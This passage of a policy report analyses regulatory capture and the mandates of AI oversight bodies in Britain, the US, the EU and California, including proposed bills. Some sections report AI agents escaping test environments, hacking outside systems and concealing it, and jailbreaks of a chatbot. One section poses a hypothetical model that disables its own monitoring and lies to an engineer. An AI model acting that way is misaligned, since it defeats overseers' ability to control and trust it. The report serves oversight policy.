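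Splitting the agency made one official clearly responsible for safety, which was probably worthwhile. But the new safety bureau still answered to the same interior secretary, president and Congress as the bureau that leased the seabed. If they want more drilling, a single-purpose safety regulator will be under pressure too.

### Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had a similar problem. It worked mainly on safety, but it belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down.

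An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made. It blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company. The regulators and the company had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the plant could cause a total loss of power. The commission also found that power companies had lobbied to delay or weaken safety rules.

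These findings come closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard than most accusations of capture after a disaster, because they identify a specific danger, a failure to deal with it, and efforts by the industry to avoid stricter rules. They also suggest that a narrow mandate is poor protection against capture if the people above the regulator want its industry to grow. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a new regulator outside the economy ministry.

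### A regulator that lenders could choose

The US Office of Thrift Supervision supervised savings institutions, known as thrifts, which specialised in home loans. It had neither a revenue-collecting division nor a ministry promoting its industry, but its funding was a weakness. It was one of two banking agencies funded by fees from the lenders they supervised, and many of those lenders could leave by choosing a different kind of licence.

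Suppose ten lenders of equal size fund an agency and are free to switch regulators. The agency proposes a strict rule on risky mortgages. If two of the lenders switch, the agency loses a fifth of its income, and the rule adds very little safety because those two keep making the same loans under another regulator.

Bagley argues that the Office of Thrift Supervision depended on offering lenders attractive rules for its existence, and that the regulator of national banks depended on doing so for much of its income. Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved to the office's supervision in 2007, shortly before the market collapsed. Congress decided to abolish the office in 2010.

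Carpenter and Moss treat this sort of competition as a plausible example of corrosive capture. The case is strong evidence against the view that a narrow mandate prevents capture by itself. It fits Macey's argument better, because the office dealt with one industry, but the lenders' freedom to switch regulators probably mattered more. Bagley would have funded the office from general taxation, which would have removed the need to attract lenders but given Congress more power over the budget. Compulsory fees that companies cannot escape by switching regulators avoid both problems.

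### How AI companies try to influence policy

AI companies are well placed to use most of these routes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and concentrated resources. It describes AI as a prime example of all three.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society about the AI industry's influence on US policy. They counted the interviews in which each method of influence was raised as important.

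| Method of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Technical and social status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda subtly. They told policymakers that regulation would help China win an AI race, or presented their own voluntary safety practices as the natural starting point for a law. A former congressional staff member said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing strategy with the military, which knows far more of the relevant statistics. A company can win such an argument without showing that its policy is good for the public.

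Most of the experts feared that influence would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews dealt with companies using regulation to hold back competitors, although that is what many people mean by capture in debates about AI. Most interviewees didn't think the industry had already captured US policy. The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, so the counts are a guide to the experts' concerns but don't measure each method's effect.

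Spending has grown quickly since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Older companies' spending has been steadier. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, roughly the same as in previous years, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

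*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the advocacy group Campaign Legal Center, counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of these groups don't disclose their donors. The total was nearly five times what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reported that groups backed by OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish legislators who promoted them.

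These totals combine spending by companies that want different things. POGO notes that some favour more oversight, so the totals exaggerate the pressure in any one direction. The spending is good evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but it doesn't show that policy changed or that the public lost. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed news coverage of major AI events and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Similarly, a pattern of influence in news reports is a good reason to investigate further, but it can't establish what officials would have done without that influence.

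People also move between AI companies and government. Michael Kratsios, who became the White House's science and technology director in 2025, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Rishi Sunak set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister in 2023 and took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. Such moves can give government expertise it badly needs, and neither example shows that a company bought a decision. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much these moves mattered in early 2024, but some expected them to matter far more once there were binding rules to interpret.

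Industry ties can also affect the research that officials rely on. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a prominent proposal for basing AI policy on scientific evidence and found that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. University researchers often need companies' computing power, which can steer them towards questions the companies find useful. An oversight body with its own researchers and computers would be less exposed to industry influence.

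A broad AI regulator might hear from many interests besides AI companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expects teachers, doctors, lawyers, media companies and others whose work AI threatens to lobby a central regulator, and regards this as a reason not to create one. Macey might welcome the competition among lobbies. But rival lobbies are useful to a safety regulator only if they care about the same decision and can understand the evidence. A lawyers' association that wants to restrict AI legal advice has little reason to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

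### Supervisors inside AI companies

A regulator can learn more about the companies it oversees by assigning staff to watch each one continuously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such staff can read internal documents, question employees and sometimes attend meetings.

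Frontier developers may need similar attention because they use powerful models internally before releasing them. An inspector who arrives only for a product launch could miss months of risky work. A permanent team could read the logs of a model's activity, ask why managers accepted a worrying test result, and try to repeat the test. The team could do much of this off-site, but it would probably have to examine a model's internal workings at the company, since sending copies of the model elsewhere would make it easier to steal.

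This arrangement reduces one risk of capture and increases several others. Supervisors would learn far more than they could from formal reports, but they would spend their days with well-paid, knowledgeable people who might become their friends or employers. They would also need wide discretion over what to investigate. They would usually have to promise confidentiality to get candid answers, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether supervisors had become too lenient or too demanding.

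In a 2025 paper on supervising frontier developers, Peter Wills proposes safeguards drawn largely from banking. Supervisors would switch to overseeing a different company at least every five years and would have to wait several years before working for one they had supervised. Other officials would review their work, and someone would be assigned to argue against the team's conclusions. Supervisors would also do some of their work outside the companies' offices.

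Rotation loses some of the knowledge that makes permanent teams valuable, but gradual rotation limits the loss. If a fifth of each team moves every year, nobody stays longer than five years, and four-fifths of the team always has at least a year's experience of the company. The waiting period may be harder to get right, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and a waiting period that covered all of them would shut an AI specialist out of much of the field.

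Wills also proposes examining the same question at several companies at once. For example, a separate team could compare how five developers test whether their models can help with cyberattacks. If one company's resident supervisors have been accepting much weaker evidence than the others, the comparison should reveal it. The comparison would not help if all five companies' supervisors had adopted the industry's view of what counts as enough testing, so the separate team would need some members who had never worked for a developer.

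A legislature could also write a minimum into the mandate, such as a set number of examinations each year, and require a public count of those completed. Supervisors would still be free to look for unexpected dangers, but the count would show if they stopped looking. Because it would reveal little about the quality of the examinations, outside reviewers would also need access to the confidential files.

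## The mandates of existing AI oversight bodies

Britain, the United States, the European Union and California have each assigned public bodies to monitor frontier AI developers. The British and American bodies test AI models but can't compel companies to do anything. Both governments changed the purposes of these bodies in 2025 without passing a law. The EU's AI Office and California's officials can enforce statutes, but they have had those powers for less than a year.

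### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025. According to the announcement in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A new team at the institute would work with the Home Office on crime, including the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

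A government spokesperson told SC UK, a cybersecurity magazine, that the institute's mandate was "now crystal clear". But the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) describes the same change as a move to "a broader mandate" covering both safety and security. Both descriptions are partly right, because the institute lost one subject and gained another. Its technical work seems to have changed less than the new name implies, since it still studies whether AI systems behave as intended (alignment) and whether they could evade human control.

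The AI Security Institute says its purpose is "equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that the institute existed to study the most advanced systems, to work with developers on security and alignment before release, and to base government policy on independent evidence (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Both descriptions are vague, and neither is law, so a minister could change the purpose again with another announcement.

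The institute has gained no statutory basis since its renaming. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for an AI regulator, says the government promised the institute a statutory basis in its response to an earlier action plan on AI. In November 2026 the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the institute "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Asked about regulation that September, Narayan (2026) replied only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

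Ministers have since gone a little further, promising in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) to consider covering loss of control over AI systems in the rules that accompany a cybersecurity bill. Those rules are meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so they wouldn't necessarily give the institute any powers of its own.

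For now the institute depends on companies' cooperation, which has sometimes been generous. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report. The same report says that the institute's researchers don't learn how companies train the leading models, but the institute says that its collaborations give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Its access is probably uneven, and no law guarantees it a minimum level.

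The institute is well funded for a body of this kind. It receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million in October.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, under President Trump. The department said the centre would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI systems, and would concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also told the centre to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which could conflict with its job of looking for faults in American companies' products.

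Congress had no part in this change of purpose, though it controls the funding. It provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). At the exchange rate in The Star's report, the British institute's yearly budget is about $88 million, nearly nine times as much.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to put the centre into law under a third name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The text before it, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would give the centre three broad tasks: measuring AI risks, including those to national and economic security; helping companies and agencies share information about those risks; and supporting continued American leadership in AI.

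The centre's listed duties would include work on seven named security threats, among them model theft and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). It would also test models under voluntary agreements with developers, help write voluntary standards and compare American AI with that of foreign adversaries. The list is open-ended, because the final duty is any other action the director considers necessary for the three broad tasks. The director would also have 180 days to publish a definition that helps determine which AI systems the centre covers.

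The bill would fix the centre's purpose more firmly than an announcement can, but the section would expire after five years. It expressly gives the director no power to regulate or enforce. It also authorises Congress to spend $20 million a year but doesn't provide the money.

The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" for the number of responsibilities the centre would have. He proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year, slightly more than the British institute's regular budget, and to remove a cap of 15 on specially paid technical experts. He withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right figures. The committee's chairman also supported more money but wanted to settle the amount later. If Congress assigns the duties without the extra money, the centre will have to neglect some of them, as Tirole's account of mission substitution would predict. The bill doesn't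 rank the duties, so the director would choose which ones to neglect.

### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created its AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. The EU's AI Act, which became law later that year, defines the office's function as "contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision" of AI systems and general-purpose models. The Act gives the Commission the powers over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the office. The Commission could therefore reorganise the office, but only EU legislators could remove its duties. In 2025 the office reported more than 125 staff, whose work covers much more than frontier models.

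Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". This list could cover almost any serious harm. A code of practice published in July 2025 is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks.

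The code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways. But combining a list of risks with a broader legal definition is a sensible way to address the weakness of closed lists. Developers know which risks they must always assess, and the definition still applies if a new risk appears.

The office's authority over companies' internal testing is less certain. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) said that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law's scope.

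The exemption covers research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent that escapes from a closed test is hard to fit into either category. Another part of the Act supports oversight before release, because it requires providers of the riskiest models to reduce systemic risks from development as well as use. If the lawyers are right, the office could inspect a model on the day of its release but might have had no authority over months of dangerous testing beforehand. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, so officials and perhaps courts may soon have to settle the question.

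### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives new tasks to existing state offices instead of creating a new regulator. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The tasks have no separate budget or staff, so observers can't use either to judge how seriously the state takes them.

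The law relies on a closed definition of catastrophic risk, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. A model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
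- evade the control of its developer or user.

An attack on a power grid doesn't fall under the second item if a criminal directs the model's every step, because a human is in charge. A million small frauds might not count either, since the damage must come from one incident.

| Hazard | UK institute's research | CAISI bill | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Named | Named | Named |
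| Cyberattacks | Yes | Named | Named | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not named | Named | Named |
| Manipulation of people | Yes | Not named | Named | Not included |
| Who can add a hazard | Ministers or the institute | The director | Developers and the AI Office, under the Act's open definition | State legislators |

The yearly reviews under California's law don't cover its definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to amend the law to add a new hazard to the list. The EPA had the power to add chemicals to its list of toxic air pollutants, though it didn't use that power for more than thirty years. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine which companies the law covers. A frontier model is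 currently one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident could also leave out important warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an incident like that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage, it is reportable only if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls and materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer could dispute every part of this test, delaying any report to regulators.

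### What outsiders can measure

In its early days, Britain's AI Security Institute reported mainly on its own growth. Its *Fourth progress report*, from 2024, listed more than 30 technical researchers, a free testing tool called Inspect, a planned San Francisco office and a partnership with its Canadian counterpart. Reporting this was reasonable for a new body, but none of it showed whether AI had become safer.

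The institute now publishes a lot about AI models themselves. Narayan cited its finding that, since late 2024, the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably manage have become twice as long every five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government press release, quotes the institute's own chief technology officer calling its public report on such trends the most robust evidence from any government body so far. These findings help ministers understand the technology, but they provide little evidence of how much difference the institute makes.

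A better measure of the institute would be what happens after it finds a weakness. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and report back. In spring 2026, his team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If the same team needed 60 hours with a later model, that model's safeguards would probably be stronger, although the company might deserve most of the credit. The institute could publish these times, and the share of reported weaknesses that companies fixed, without revealing how any attack worked.

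The CAISI bill would require a yearly report to Congress on the centre's budget and on any goals and metrics it uses to judge its work. But the centre would choose those metrics itself, which would tempt it to set easy targets. The same temptation weakens Jung's evidence on federal agencies. The director could also decide whether to publish each evaluation.

Compliance with California's law is the easiest to check. Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, and officials can count incident reports that arrive after the usual 15-day deadline. It is too early to judge the law's results, though, because the state's first annual incident summaries are not due until 2027. The EU AI Office's enforcement record is even shorter.

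### Who oversees the overseers

British MPs have been active despite the lack of a statute. On October 13, 2026, they questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four AI companies and finally the institute and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Their report the next month identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of agreed risk thresholds, of a legal right to examine models and of any power to stop a release. All of these were complaints about the government's framework, because MPs can hardly accuse the institute of breaching duties that Parliament never gave it.

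An accident at the institute made this problem more obvious. During a July 2026 cybersecurity test with internet access, a model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute stopped the relevant work, investigated, published its findings and is now tightening its controls. That was a responsible reaction, but the institute was investigating itself, and no statute required it to publish anything.

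The AI Security Institute's position in government also depends on who is prime minister. In July 2026 Andy Burnham merged its parent department with the business department, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026). When the institute's directors posted de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on November 30, its website still listed it under the old department. For a time the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave it unusual access to power. She left both full-time jobs in September for personal reasons, though the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) says she would keep advising the government part-time.

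The American bill would make some of this access more secure. The director would have a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Two congressional committees would receive the yearly report. But the commerce secretary, through an under secretary, would still appoint the director, and the bill gives the director no protection from dismissal.

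California's attorney general is in a stronger position, because voters elect them and the president can't remove them. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which answers to the European Parliament. Companies can challenge the Commission's fines in court.

### New tasks since 2025

The British institute's work has grown since the government said it was narrowing the institute's focus. Ministers, rather than any new discovery about frontier models, prompted the creation of its criminal misuse team. Studying how people abuse AI is the same kind of work the institute already did, but much of the harm from abusive images comes from ordinary image generators, so this looks like mild mission creep.

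The institute's work on accidents involving AI agents is easier to defend, because it already studied autonomous AI and the task arose from the incidents of summer 2026. The government asked the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to work out how to respond to such events, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. The Treasury's October package also mentioned technical standards, another task that can grow. The extra £120 million should reduce the danger that new tasks crowd out model testing, though the Treasury didn't say how many years the money would cover.

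CAISI must support American leadership in AI and also find faults in American models, and these goals can conflict. If it found a serious weakness in a leading American model shortly before a rival Chinese release, publishing the finding might serve the second goal but harm the first. CAISI can't regulate, so it isn't a multiple-purpose regulator, but its staff could face similar confusion about priorities.

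### Dependence on the companies

Voluntary access gives companies influence over the British and American bodies, even if nobody intends it. If the British institute publishes a harsh assessment of one developer's model, the developer can delay access to the next one, and the institute would lose the information that makes it useful. Its staff might soften a report to prevent this without being asked.

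The AI Security Institute's record is somewhat reassuring, since it openly reports that it has broken the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. But it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't check whether the published findings are typical. It also has close research ties with developers. According to its website, it recently expanded a partnership with Google DeepMind.

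Money and careers add to the pressure. Most of the institute's staff can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers from AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic after he joined, which removed an obvious conflict of interest but cost him a considerable sum.

Other British bodies have been less careful. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds advanced research. The MP Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a House of Commons letter to Narayan. A new government laboratory for AI and biological threats will also receive up to £200 million in credits to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These ties give officials more reasons to stay on good terms with the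 companies, though they don't prove that the companies changed British policy.

Under the American bill, the centre couldn't publish a company's information without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more as a result. But if the centre learned from a developer's documents that a model was dangerous, regulators would need to obtain the evidence some other way.

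The EU AI Office can demand information, so a developer can't simply end the relationship. California relies more on developers' judgment, because they write their own safety frameworks and are the first to decide whether an incident meets the legal definition. If a developer decides that an incident doesn't qualify, the state may never hear about it.

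## Proposed US mandates for overseeing frontier AI developers

A bipartisan House bill would apply a definition much like California's nationwide. One Senate bill lists a far wider range of dangers, and another would ban the most capable systems and create a cabinet department to enforce the ban. None of the three had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

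### Three routes to catastrophe

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the CAISI bill, introduced the FRONTIER Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees that day and lists no further action by early September.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses most of California's definition of catastrophic risk, including its thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also lists nearly the same three causes: help with a weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; and escape from the control of a developer or user.

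The main difference is that the first route includes cyber weapons. If a criminal used a model to write malware that shut down a power grid, the bill would therefore probably cover the attack, as long as the damage was large enough and the model's help wasn't publicly available. California's law may not cover such an attack.

This list is fairly precise, but the standard for judging a developer's safety measures is not. The measures are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $20 billion but could cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. An assessor who puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent will expect a loss of $10 billion and approve the measures, while one who puts it at 3 percent will expect a loss of $30 billion and reject them. There is no long record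 of past AI disasters to show which assessor is right. The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill sorts developers into three tiers. Each higher tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
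| Large frontier developer | Over three years, has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through a yearly outside audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI | Hire a licensed private body to assess its safety continuously |

Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, defended this as a targeted approach that focuses on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

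A new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. This protects small companies from mission creep, since the official couldn't extend the law to them. But under the bill the official must also consider advances in the efficiency of AI training, which would usually be a reason to lower the computing threshold. If a dangerous ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to produce today and the amount needed halves every year, a developer could produce it with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. The law wouldn't cover that model unless Congress amended it.

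Congress would also have to act before the law could cover a new kind of catastrophe. The under secretary could write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, but couldn't add a fourth route to the definition.

### Private assessors with a federal licence

Private bodies called independent verification organizations, or IVOs, would assess very large developers. To get a licence, an IVO would have to show the under secretary that it was independent of the AI industry and had adequate methods. It would then report on its client at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommended fixes, and the IVO would have another week to say whether that was enough. Under the bill, later rules would set out when a fix is compulsory.

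Because each developer would choose its own IVO, the IVOs could compete to be lenient, as bank regulators did before 2008. The small number of clients increases this risk, since an IVO with two equally large clients would lose half its income if one moved to a rival.

The bill has several defences against this. An IVO must send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a softer version first. The under secretary can order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. But the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, which may be necessary to attract any applicants but removes one reason to be careful.

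Every year the GAO would report to Congress on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were. This form of police patrol is useful because outsiders would rarely know enough about an assessor to raise an alarm. Auditors could count how much of an IVO's income came from one client and how many of its staff used to work for developers, but they would find it much harder to tell whether its judgments were too generous.

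Private assessors may not be needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a related framework that also relies on them. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could assess them faster and more independently than private assessors could.

### Emergency orders

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could order its developer to suspend or restrict work on it, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. A developer that broke an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

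Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days and a twice-yearly report on how the power was used. Legislators would learn quickly if the secretary used the power too freely. They would learn less about cases where the secretary should have acted but didn't, though an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours.

An explicit power to stop a model should also hold up better in court than a general duty to prevent unreasonable risk, since judges now want clear authority for drastic measures. But the power applies only to the three listed routes, and only once a catastrophe is present or impending. Evidence that a rare disaster is impending may arrive very late.

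The bill would give this power to the head of a department whose main job is to promote American business. It would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That makes it clear whom to blame, but it leaves the decision to a department with a strong interest in the industry's growth. Japan's nuclear safety agency was in a similar position before the Fukushima disaster.

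### An office created in one line

Critics of the bill complain that it barely creates the office that would do most of the work. The under secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license IVOs, review every incident report from a developer and maintain a register. Yet the post appears only in a line of the definitions, which provides for the commerce secretary to appoint the under secretary. The bill authorises no budget and no special power to hire technical experts. The office could charge fees, but only enough to pay for the register.

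The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises an earlier draft that would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department. According to the critics, that draft also authorised $100 million a year, about ten times CAISI's current funding. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISI, so the new office would apparently have to find its own experts.

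Congress can still add money and staff as the bill moves forward. If it doesn't, the EPA's experience with toxic air pollution suggests that the 180-day deadlines will be missed. Delay would do unusual damage because it would also postpone the bill's most demanding duty. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the under secretary had licensed one with room for new clients, so they would never need one if the office never issued a licence.

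State law would not fill the gap, because the bill bars states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside assessment of those risks, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53 among the laws the bill targets. State attorneys general could receive federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules, which preserves some of the independent enforcement that Barkow recommends. But the bill does not delay its limits on state law, so California's reporting system could lose its force before the federal one was ready.

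### Three events under the bill's definitions

Developers would have to report four kinds of critical safety incident: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and certain kinds of deception.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A similar break-in that injured nobody and cost a few million dollars would fall far short of a catastrophe, but it would probably count as loss of control under the bill. Unlike California's law, the bill doesn't require loss of control to hurt anyone, and it covers models that a company uses only internally. The developer would have 72 hours to report the break-in.

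The developer could still object, because the bill does not define "loss of control". If staff could shut the agents down within an hour, the developer might say it had been in control throughout. An emergency order would be harder to justify than a report. The commerce secretary would have to show that something much worse was impending, such as an attack on hospitals, and the developer might already have fixed the flaw.

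The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the July incident to Europe's AI Office. The paper contrasts this disclosure with assessments suggesting that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

A model that deceives its developer without causing harm is a closer case. Suppose a model working inside a company switches off part of the software that monitors it, then tells an engineer that everything is running normally. The engineer notices the next day, before anything else has gone wrong. The model has used deception to subvert monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke it. But the event is reportable as deception only if it also shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", as under California's law. The developer would judge that first, and could decide the behaviour was an odd but harmless mistake. An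 IVO might find the episode in the company's records, but only very large developers would have an IVO.

The same thing wouldn't count as a reportable incident if it happened in a test designed to provoke deception. This exception makes some sense, because without it the developers that tested most thoroughly would have the most incidents to report. But it also excludes the tests in which developers are most likely to catch deception early.

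The bill would mostly not cover damage spread over many small incidents, because the damage has to come from a single incident. A million frauds that each took $2,000 would total $2 billion, twice the threshold for property damage, and the definition of theft includes fraud. The government could argue that the frauds were one incident if one group of agents ran the whole scheme without human direction, but not if thousands of criminals each used the same model. In that case, developers wouldn't have to report the frauds, and IVOs wouldn't have to consider them.

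Other laws would help to some extent. The FTC has used its unfairness power against small unauthorised charges on many people's telephone bills, and the bill lets states keep their consumer-protection laws for people who use AI. But the bill seems to stop states from making developers report *any* "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", a much wider category than the federal list of reportable incidents covers. Developers might then have no duty to tell any American government about the frauds.

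### A list that covers almost everything

In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* recorded no floor debate as of June 2026.

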